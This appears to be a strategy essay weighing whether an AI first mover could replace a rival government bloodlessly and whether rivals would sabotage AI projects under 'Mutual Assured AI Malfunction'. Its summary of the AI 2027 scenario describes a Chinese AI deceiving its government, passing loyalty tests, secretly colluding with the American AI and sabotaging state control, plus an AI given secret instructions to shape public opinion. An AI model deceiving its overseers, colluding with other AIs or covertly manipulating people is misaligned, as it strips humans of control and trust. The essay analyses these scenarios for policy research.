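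Alexander's first mover, however, is a country that uses an AI. If the AI obeys its owners, it might reduce their uncertainty and costs, but they would still have limited aims, moral rules and factions. The second and fourth restraints could even become stronger, since officials might fear what their own president would do with the AI. Bostrom's list is therefore a better reason to expect early action from an uncontrolled AI than from a government.

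American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese programme. In 1963 Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating against it, without success. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. By then the United States had tens of thousands of warheads and accurate means of delivering them, so weakness explains less of its restraint than it did in 1947. A State Department analysis had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks. A Chinese superintelligence might change it a great deal more, so this precedent is only partly encouraging.

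### How far the analogy goes

The comparison holds in that the American monopoly was temporary, some very intelligent people wanted to exploit it, and the United States could not be sure its weapons would work as planned. The comparison is less convincing on four other points.

- **Visibility of the lead.** After Hiroshima everyone knew that America had the bomb, whereas a company or government could keep a superintelligence secret. Alexander's America also knows that Russia will have the bomb next year. The real one did not. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the test came within weeks. A first mover that misjudged its lead in the same way would feel little pressure to act until it was too late.
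- **Speed.** America's ability to hurt the Soviet Union grew slowly and did not peak when the monopoly ended. Its stockpile rose from 170 bombs in 1949 to 841 in 1952, while the Soviets still had few, so an American attack might have had better odds a few years after the monopoly than during it. An AI's advantage in cyberattack could expire within months.
- **A nuclear-armed rival.** Stalin could not bomb American cities in 1949, and the threat he could make was to overrun Western Europe. Truman held back even without the danger of retaliation that a first mover would face today.
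- **Cost in lives.** This difference helps Alexander most, since using the monopoly could have killed millions of people. But a harmless method would not have answered every objection in NSC-68. Western Europeans could still have doubted that an unprovoked overthrow of the Soviet government was just, and somebody would still have had to govern the country afterwards.

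## Test whether a rival government could be replaced without bloodshed

Alexander's premise 4 is that a bloodless route to regime change exists, but he does not define "bloodless". It could mean that nobody dies during the takeover, that nobody dies because of it in the years afterwards, or that the first mover makes a threat and never has to carry it out.

A takeover that involves little fighting can still lead to many deaths later. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, demanding new governments and the entry of Soviet troops. All three gave in quickly, with almost no fighting. A year later the Soviet authorities deported tens of thousands of people from these countries, and many of them died.

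The deaths leaders expect on the day of the operation probably matter most for predicting what they will do. A president with scruples might approve a plan that kills nobody this week without thinking hard about the next ten years. But anyone judging whether the president was right has to count the later deaths too.

### The coup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) contains the most detailed depiction of a bloodless takeover. The takeover occurs in the "slowdown" ending, in which the leading American company stops to fix its AI and humans keep control.

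In February 2028 of this story, an American AI tells the President he can hold back, make a deal with China, or race until America can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot." He chooses to race, and America has a superintelligence by April. By June China has its own superhuman AI, DeepCent-2. In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American AI and admits that it does not care about China at all. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, and DeepCent-2 will let America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. Both countries then sign a peace treaty, and the mechanism that enforces it also secretly enforces the AIs' bargain. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a coup leads to elections.

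For this to happen, a good deal has to be true:

- **China trusts its own AI with nearly everything.** DeepCent-2 advises the government, works inside the military and may be running security at China's data centres.
- **That AI is disloyal, and China cannot find out.** American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 probably has goals of its own. The Chinese suspect a trick, run some tests, and wrongly conclude that it is loyal.
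- **The American AI is loyal.** It tells the White House about the whole secret conversation.
- **The two AIs can hold each other to a deal.** They design a third AI to enforce it, and both countries install chips that can run nothing else.
- **Enough Chinese people protest, and nobody with a gun stops them.** Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say what the soldiers and police officers do.

The negotiation between the AIs takes up most of a chapter, but the coup gets one sentence, which describes it as "bloodless" without explaining why nobody dies.

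The story also fits Alexander's argument poorly. His first mover acts before the rival has a superintelligence, but in *AI 2027* the coup is possible only because China already has one and has given it authority, including access to the police and the army. America also waits about two years after getting its superintelligence, and for most of that time the two countries have a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the ending a forecast, not a recommendation, and say its technical assumptions about making AI loyal are optimistic.

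Other writers have mostly left the question open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 unanswered questions, including some about non-violent ways to use a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher suggest demonstrating the capability or promising to share its benefits, and they ask whether persuasion alone could work and whether cyberattacks would be enough. They think racing for such an advantage is a bad idea regardless.

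### An ultimatum

The simplest method is to show the rival's leaders that they have lost and tell them to leave. Something like this worked in Haiti in September 1994. American paratroopers were already in the air when the military ruler, Raoul Cédras, agreed to step down, and he went into exile in Panama the next month. Even so, a firefight a few days after the landing killed ten Haitians.

Cédras knew what force he faced, could not hurt the United States, and had somewhere safe to go. The leaders of a nuclear-armed rival might not be able to see the weapon threatening them, could do terrible harm to the first mover, and would find it harder to trust an offer of exile.

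Whether the rival's leaders should surrender depends heavily on the exile they are offered. Suppose they value staying in power at 1 and being overthrown at 0. If surrender means prison, it might be worth 0.05 to them, so they should refuse whenever they see more than a 5% chance of staying in power. If it means a safe and comfortable exile worth 0.5, they should refuse only if they put that chance above 50%. A generous offer could therefore do more to secure surrender than a slightly more frightening weapon. But the commitment problem arises again, because leaders who have given up their army cannot make anyone honour the offer.

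Regime change is the hardest demand to enforce by threat because the rival's leaders may expect prison or death whatever they do. They would then have little to lose by threatening nuclear war, and they may persuade themselves that the first mover will back down. Threats by nuclear states have a mediocre record even when the demands are smaller.

### Whether to reveal the capability

The rival's leaders also have to believe the threat. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union keeps it secret.

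That machine would still have worked if it had been announced, but many real capabilities are covert in Pimpale's sense, and useless once the opponent knows about them. In the 1960s, the United States kept quiet about its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines because the Soviets might have responded by making them quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

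Like Japan in 1904, a first mover cannot bargain with such a capability while keeping it hidden. If it describes the capability without proof, the rival may think it is bluffing, much as the Chinese officials in *AI 2027* dismiss a true warning. But demonstrating the capability would show the rival what to fix.

Green and Long suggest that a government should ask how unique the capability is and how easily the opponent could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets, once aware of the weaknesses it exploited, could probably have fixed them fairly cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about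 shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications in response. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's longer article on the same problem, similarly concludes that in peacetime competition states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the opponent may not be able to counter.

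A superintelligence might make the choice easier if it could find hundreds of flaws in the rival's networks. The first mover could then use one to show what it can do and keep the rest. But the demonstration would prompt the rival to search for similar flaws, and the first mover would not know how many remained.

A government can also take a middle course and show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the Pentagon apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a government can reveal a capability without the technical details. He adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all.

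This is the most promising version of the ultimatum, but the stealth campaign had a much easier task. It only had to make Soviet planners more cautious, and it could take years. An ultimatum has to make a government resign, perhaps within weeks, because of a weapon it does not understand. The first mover's own officials might not understand it either. In American war games, secret programmes sometimes appear as what one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", meaning that players have to trust that the programmes exist and will work.

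### Disrupting the state's means of control

The first mover could try to make the rival government unable to govern instead of asking it to leave. The AI would interfere with the systems that leaders use to command the police, pay officials and watch the population, until orders from the capital had no effect.

To replace a government this way, the AI would have to disrupt many separate systems at about the same time, and officials would have to be unable to coordinate through radios, messengers or people they know. Someone inside the country would have to be ready to take over, and the army would have to accept them. For the operation to be bloodless, the disruption would also have to spare hospitals, water and food deliveries, which may depend on the same networks.

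Part of this is becoming easier because AI is improving quickly at attacking software, as AISI's tests in 2026 showed. But we learn little from even a successful break-in about whether police officers would go home when their computers stop working.

Even *AI 2027*, whose writers expect a great deal of AI, describes fairly modest effects from cyberattacks alone. In its scenario, by February 2028 America can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupt the zone where China does its AI research, and they slow Chinese progress by 40%. That figure is a guess, and it refers to a delay to one programme. Kokotajlo and colleagues also read an older theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour the defender in cyberwarfare. The Chinese government in their scenario loses control only when the AI it relies on turns against it.

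A government that automates its police and army becomes more vulnerable to being replaced without bloodshed. Corrupting a million police officers may be much harder than corrupting one system that gives them all their instructions. A cautious rival could keep people in the chain of command, though this would make its forces somewhat less efficient. Rulers who worry about coups already have a reason to do this.

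### Persuading the public or the elite

An AI might instead talk people into changing their government. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander reports that the team debated whether to include "superpersuasion" and weakly predicted that it was possible. He argues that charisma is an ordinary skill and that there is no reason for its upper limit to be the most charming person alive. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI with a state's resources could easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns.

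There is now some good evidence on part of this question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared them with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

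The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though they could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | Extra shift produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
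| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

43 of the debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 points after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

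This supports Alexander's prediction up to a point, since none of the human persuaders reliably did better than the AI. But the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from saying more, rather than from charisma. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as short and as slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted very well how much people changed their views. Whether the claims were true did not seem to matter much.

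The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Toppling a government is very different from persuading these participants, who were paid volunteers that had agreed to talk to a stranger and could lose at most a pound. Somebody who joins a protest in Beijing could lose a career or go to prison. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action. They also point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them. China already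 blocks many foreign websites, and the rival's government would try to keep this AI out.

The fading matters less for a protest movement, which needs people to act in the same week, not ten months later. But they also need to believe that others will act, and many people who dislike their government stay at home because they expect everyone else to. An AI that separately convinced each of them that the government was bad would not solve this problem, although it might help them find each other if they could avoid the police.

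Persuading the elite takes fewer conversations, but each one is more dangerous. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Even on the very generous assumption that an AI could persuade officials to join a coup at the same rate, it would have to approach about 21 to recruit ten. The other 11 would then know about the plot and have strong reason to report it. A better AI could choose its targets more carefully, but it would need to be right about nearly all of them. Officials also listen to colleagues they have known for decades, and the experiments did not test the AI against anyone the listener already trusted.

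### What happened when governments tried it

States have long tried to replace each other's governments. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled the best dataset on covert attempts. According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of her book *Covert Regime Change*, she identified 70 American attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 covert and 6 overt.

O'Rourke writes, in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's review, that 39 of the 64 covert operations failed to replace their targets. That leaves 25 successes, or 39%. America's role in most of the failures became public, which made a bad relationship worse. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes her finding that most of the operations did not stay secret and that many backfired unexpectedly.

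A nuclear-armed rival would probably be harder to overthrow than the average country on her list. The covert methods included supporting coups and dissidents and interfering in elections, according to another War on the Rocks article on the book. Election interference works only where elections decide who governs, so it would be little use against China. In the 1950s the CIA supported Tibetan rebels and Chinese Nationalist troops on China's borders, but the Communist government survived.

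In *Catastrophic Success*, the political scientist Alexander Downes studied what followed successful foreign-imposed regime changes around the world over the past two centuries. According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs, regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and does not make conflict between the intervening and target states less likely. The last finding matters here because the first mover would be acting to remove a future threat.

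More than 40% of countries that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Sometimes the killing is part of suppressing what remains of the old regime. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion removed Béla Kun's Communist government, and the "White Terror" under his successor, Miklós Horthy, killed roughly 5,000 people.

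If 40% of O'Rourke's 25 successes had led to civil war, 15 would have avoided one, or 23% of the attempts. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from a different set of cases that includes invasions, and because countries that attract foreign intervention are often already unstable. But a civil war in a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads could be far worse than any in these datasets, even if it were much less likely.

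### Whether better planning would help

A defender of premise 4 can reply that people ran all these operations, and that they misread foreign politics, trusted the wrong exiles and let secrets out. A superintelligence might make none of these mistakes, in which case the CIA's 39% success rate would not show how often it could succeed.

If many attempts failed because somebody talked or because planners misjudged who would change sides, better intelligence should make the operation itself more likely to succeed. On ISSF, a forum for security scholars, one contributor to a discussion of O'Rourke's book notes that technology has already lowered the barriers to meddling in foreign elections, though analysts disagree about whether such meddling is likely to succeed.

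It is less convincing about the aftermath. States that intervened in the 21st century had far better weapons, surveillance and communications than Romania had in 1919. Yet a note on Downes's book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, observes that the regimes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya were easy to remove but hard to replace. A large improvement in technology has therefore made governments easier to remove without making them much easier to replace. The comparison is imperfect because most of that improvement was in firepower, whereas an AI would mainly improve planning.

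Some of the difficulty comes from conflicts of interest that planning cannot remove. A leader whom foreigners put in power has to satisfy both the foreigners and the people at home, who want different things. If the leader obeys the foreigners, people at home may rebel, and if the leader doesn't, the intervention has achieved little. An AI could look for the candidate who would cause the least trouble, or make the country rich enough that people cared less. In *AI 2027*, AI brings enormous wealth before the coup, and that may do more to keep the peace than clever planning does. But creating that wealth takes time, which a first mover in a hurry does not have.

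The rival government would have AI too. Even a system some months behind the best could help it watch its officials for signs of disloyalty, and a government that expects an AI-assisted coup will probably use one this way.

Better forecasts might also lead to fewer attempts at regime change. According to War on the Rocks, American policymakers in the Cold War saw regime change as simpler than negotiating with stubborn leaders, but it was usually slower and harder than they imagined. If overconfidence caused many of the failures, an honest and accurate AI adviser would have advised against most of the operations. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander himself hopes that people will ask superhuman forecasters what happens if they strike a bargain with China.

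### Law and legitimacy

International law forbids most ways a country could replace a rival government, even if no one dies. The United Nations Charter bans the use or threat of force against a state's political independence, so an ultimatum backed by force is illegal even if the first mover never carries it out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement that a state signs because of such a threat is void.

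International law bars states from intervening in each other's internal affairs, even without force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It held that intervention is wrongful when one state uses coercion over matters another state may decide freely, including its choice of political system. Disabling a government's means of control to replace it would almost certainly meet that test. Persuasion is harder to classify because an argument is not normally coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether covert campaigns that deceive people on a large scale are coercive.

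The Security Council can authorise force, as it did in 1994 to restore Haiti's elected president, but it could not do so against China or Russia because either could veto the resolution. A powerful state can also ignore the law, as the United States did when it rejected the Nicaragua judgment and vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. A first mover would probably worry more about its allies' reactions than about a court.

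Some people would say that the law protects the Chinese government when it should protect the Chinese people. The government does not let its citizens vote it out, and it imprisons people who organise against it. A coup that killed nobody and led to free elections might give citizens more say over their government than they have now. This argument is serious, and stronger if the coup really is bloodless.

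The case for a bloodless coup depends on what comes after it. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs discuss replacing the Chinese government with an American "puppet state", and countries later join a world government under obvious American control. In the scenario, the American government has also released an AI to its own public with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. Chinese voters might get much of their information from the system that overthrew their last government, and it is hard to say how free an election would be under those conditions. The first mover would also be deciding on its own which governments should stay in power.

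Kokotajlo and colleagues give the clearest reason not to treat an absence of deaths as decisive. In an appendix, they suggest that if the small committee in charge of the American AI wanted to end democracy in the United States, the AI could find a non-violent way to do it, as it did in China in their scenario. Few Americans would accept such a coup just because nobody died in it.

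## Predict what the rival would do before the capability is used

A government that expects a foreign AI to overthrow it has little reason to wait to see whether the coup will be bloodless. Its best chance to prevent the coup is before the AI is finished, because afterwards it may be unable to resist at all. The rival therefore has an incentive to act before the first mover is ready, much like the first mover's incentive to act before the rival catches up. Premise 5, that the rival foresees all this and acts first, depends on the rival having this incentive.

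### How fear can feed on itself

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described a related danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

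Precautions make the fear worse because they look like preparations. If America moved its AI research underground to protect it from sabotage, Chinese officials might conclude that it was about to make a bid for dominance. If China broke into an American company's network to learn how far the research had got, it could later use the same access to do damage. Americans who discovered the intrusion could not tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage, and might rush to finish the research before any damage was done. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that even an unjustified fear of a nuclear first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

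The rival has an advantage over Schelling's householder because the weapon it fears does not exist yet. It probably has weeks or months to think, and it can do many things short of attacking. But it has to judge an unfinished system from its spies' reports.

### When sabotage would pay

The rival's decision comes down to a comparison, as the first mover's does. Sabotage is worth attempting if

*s* × *u* × *L* > *m*,

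where

- *s* is the chance that the sabotage works,
- *u* is the chance that the first mover would otherwise use its advantage against the rival,
- *L* is the rival's loss if that happens, and
- *m* is the cost of the sabotage, including the risk of war.

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *m* is 8. If *u* is 0.2, sabotage reduces the rival's expected loss by 10, which is more than *m*, so the rival acts. If *u* is 0.1, the reduction is only 5, so it holds back. The decision changes when *u* is 0.16. Nobody can estimate another government's intentions that precisely, so two competent intelligence agencies could look at the same evidence and give opposite advice.

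*L* is the loss to whoever makes the decision, so rulers may put it near 100 even for a bloodless coup. A bloodless method also raises *u*, because it makes the first mover more willing to act. Premise 4 therefore makes sabotage more likely, even though it sounds like the reassuring part of Alexander's argument.

Schelling's problem appears once *u* depends on what the first mover expects. Suppose *u* is 0.1 when the first mover feels safe, and rises steadily to 0.4 when it is certain that sabotage is coming. Either expectation is then self-fulfilling, because the rival has no reason to attack when *u* is 0.1 and a strong reason to attack when *u* is 0.4. With these numbers, the peaceful outcome breaks down if anything, even a false rumour, leads the first mover to put the chance of sabotage above 20%.

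Failed sabotage could also anger the first mover. If a failed attempt raised *u* from 0.2 to 0.3, the rival's expected loss would be 20 if it did nothing and 15 if it tried sabotage. Trying would then reduce the expected loss by only 5, and the rival would hold back. A first mover can therefore partly protect its project by making clear that it would respond badly to an attack, though this will hardly reassure the rival about its intentions.

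The rival also has more than one method. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost for three of them, using invented numbers and keeping *L* at 100.

| Method | *s* | *m* | *u* = 0.1 | *u* = 0.2 | *u* = 0.6 | *u* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Covert physical sabotage | 0.5 | 8 | −3 | 2 | 22 | 37 |
| Missile strikes | 0.8 | 30 | −22 | −14 | 18 | 42 |

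On these numbers, a mildly worried rival tries a cyberattack and a very worried one turns to physical sabotage. A rival uses missiles only if it puts the chance of being attacked above about 73%. Strikes on data centres, Alexander's example, therefore require a more worried rival than the other responses do. If premise 5 comes true, it will more likely be through a cyberattack or sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

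*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, builds a whole theory of deterrence on the rival's incentive. The reasoning behind MAIM runs roughly as follows:

- A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop weapons that let it dominate every other state, perhaps including nuclear-armed ones.
- If that state lost control of its AI, the AI would endanger everyone else too. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
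- Promises of good behaviour do not help, because rivals cannot trust them.
- Advanced AI projects are easy to damage. They need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, the companies that run them have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
- Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that seems about to give one state dominance. Since every state can foresee this, none dares to try.

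The risk that the first mover loses control of its AI can change the result of the decision rule. Suppose the rival puts *u* at only 0.1 but sees another 0.1 chance that the first mover's AI escapes and does equal harm. The total is 0.2, which is enough for the rival to act under the original numbers. So even a first mover with entirely peaceful intentions could provoke sabotage if it looked careless.

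Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses ranging from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. They want states to arrange these on an escalation ladder, so that a worried government starts with something small and its rival has time to back down.

Despite its similar name, MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. Under MAIM, the rival destroys the project before anyone has attacked. In a reply to critics for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of retaliation, since Iran had no nuclear weapons.

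Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM describes the world as it is, because major powers are already approaching a condition in which each could cripple the others' AI projects and would do so if sufficiently alarmed. They also recommend making this condition more stable, with data centres far from cities, agreed escalation ladders and inspections. Only the description helps to predict what a rival would do.

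Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates probabilities for the descriptive claim, with China as the rival. He sees about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect that, he sees about a 60% chance that it delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he sees about a 60% chance that America backs down. The probability that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

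His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China's sabotage succeeds and America presses on anyway. The chance that China acts effectively is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and America does not back down in two fifths of those cases. These are one analyst's guesses, and he points out that China's choice depends partly on how it expects America to respond. But anyone who finds them reasonable should take premise 5 seriously and should not assume that the result would be a stable standoff.

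### Whether the rival would notice in time

In nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack is the obvious trigger for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI has no comparable trigger. A country could approach superintelligence through a long series of small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. It might also hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even a rival that saw everything might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting system was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

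Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that there is a natural threshold, the point at which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. They call this an intelligence recursion. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that it could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. No country has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly what would provoke an American response.

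Vague threats often work, but the power grid is a poor comparison because a nationwide blackout is a single event that everyone would notice. Automating AI research is a gradual process, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages have arguably begun, since AI engineering already relies so much on coding agents. If so, companies are already moving towards the proposed threshold, and there is no particular day when a government has to decide that they have crossed it.

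Delaney notes that if the transition is too fast, China may miss it, and if it is too slow, America may never gain a decisive advantage. He expects it to take months to years, which would give China time to react. He also expects Chinese spies to follow American progress fairly well, since American companies probably cannot keep them out. Working out what the progress meant would be harder, because an agency could steal accurate test scores for a new model and still not know whether the model could bring down a government.

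### How much time sabotage would buy

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that cyberattacks or human saboteurs could reliably delay a serious project even by months, and is not sure such a delay would achieve much. He expects both methods to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and as companies defend themselves properly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere.

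Damaging the entire American or Chinese AI industry would be a far larger task. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says it would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which neither country could do without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to cripple an industry, but a weaker one to trying to delay one company's most advanced system, which may depend on a handful of sites.

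Modest sabotage could be enough. Delaney points out that computing power is still very concentrated, and that defending it would take time and money. He also suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or simply claim that it had. Either might make America afraid to use those models for anything military, and the bluff would take almost no resources and kill nobody.

The value of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. In Alexander's example America leads by three months, so a three-month delay would erase the lead and a six-month delay would put China three months ahead. This makes sabotage much more useful than Zvi suggests, at least in that example. But sabotage would not end the danger. After a six-month delay, America would have three months to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, and the recent attack would give it a motive to retaliate.

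A delay might not deter anyone from trying, however. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which stops its programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, a state that carries on still has a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, which it would give up by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in AI Frontiers that threats can still slow the project, because the developer has to spend heavily on protection. Refusing all talks would also reveal the developer's intentions, which other governments could use to justify stronger measures. That seems right, but it describes an escalating conflict rather than successful deterrence.

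### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A government that threatens sabotage has to consider what the victim would do in return. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy document under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that America would know were non-nuclear, so American officials could have only minutes to decide whether one heading for a data centre carried a nuclear warhead.

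History gives a would-be first mover some reason to doubt that a rival will carry out its threats. Zvi mentions North Korea, which built nuclear weapons after gambling correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He thinks MAIM works only if everyone believes that superintelligence is coming, that a rival believes it too, that the rival will act, and that its action will either succeed or lead to total war. He thinks the main danger is that one side will make a real threat and the other won't believe it.

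Hendrycks and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that attitudes will change as events unfold, as they did with nuclear weapons, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion. Governments may well come to accept this view, but MAD became established only years after two atomic bombings had left no doubt about what the weapon could do. A rival that needs an equally clear demonstration of superintelligence before it acts will get it too late.

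A government can make its threats more believable by starting small. A few cyberattacks would show that it was serious and leave time for talks. The table of methods predicts roughly the same approach. But cyberattacks between great powers are already routine, which makes them a poor warning. An American company that finds intruders in its network may report them to the police and carry on, without realising that Beijing meant the intrusion as a final warning.

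### Whether MAIM invites the war it should prevent

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. The Cold War rivals didn't attack each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first. A state that finished its superintelligence before being attacked could also block the attack, so its rival has a reason to strike early, when the evidence is weakest. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

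Secrecy adds to the risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, which is one of the standard causes of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept in AI Frontiers that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They even write that without cooperation, escalation between rational states is "unavoidable". This is a reasonable defence of their policy, but it comes close to conceding the critics' point about what a rival would do.

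They also raise the possibility that a third country would attack. Russia's AI industry is too weak to catch up, and they suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China does. Alexander's story has two players, but the most desperate state may be outside the race, so America could reach an understanding with China and still face an attack from Russia.

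More fundamentally, Mazarr doubts that the crisis would arrive at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with discoveries taking years to turn into products and weapons. In that case, no single moment would offer one state total dominance, and no rival would have to choose between attacking and surrendering. He prefers a strategy based on restraint and resilience. He accepts, however, that a government might still attack if it wrongly expected a sudden leap. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly warns about races driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

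### Why preventive war is still doubtful

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. America and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war to stop the other from training an AI model, which looks to most people like harmless, ordinary business.

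However, a run of frightening demonstrations could persuade a government that had held back out of disbelief to change its mind within weeks, when there was little time left for careful thought. The other two reasons for restraint are more likely to last, because a leader who fully believed in superintelligence would still have to worry about failure and nuclear retaliation.

Against these doubts, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

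Soviet missiles in Cuba would have weakened America's position but would not have let Moscow dominate it. Even so, President Kennedy accepted a risk of war that he put at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If losing to a superintelligence is worse than tolerating those missiles, a government that believed in the threat might accept the same risk.

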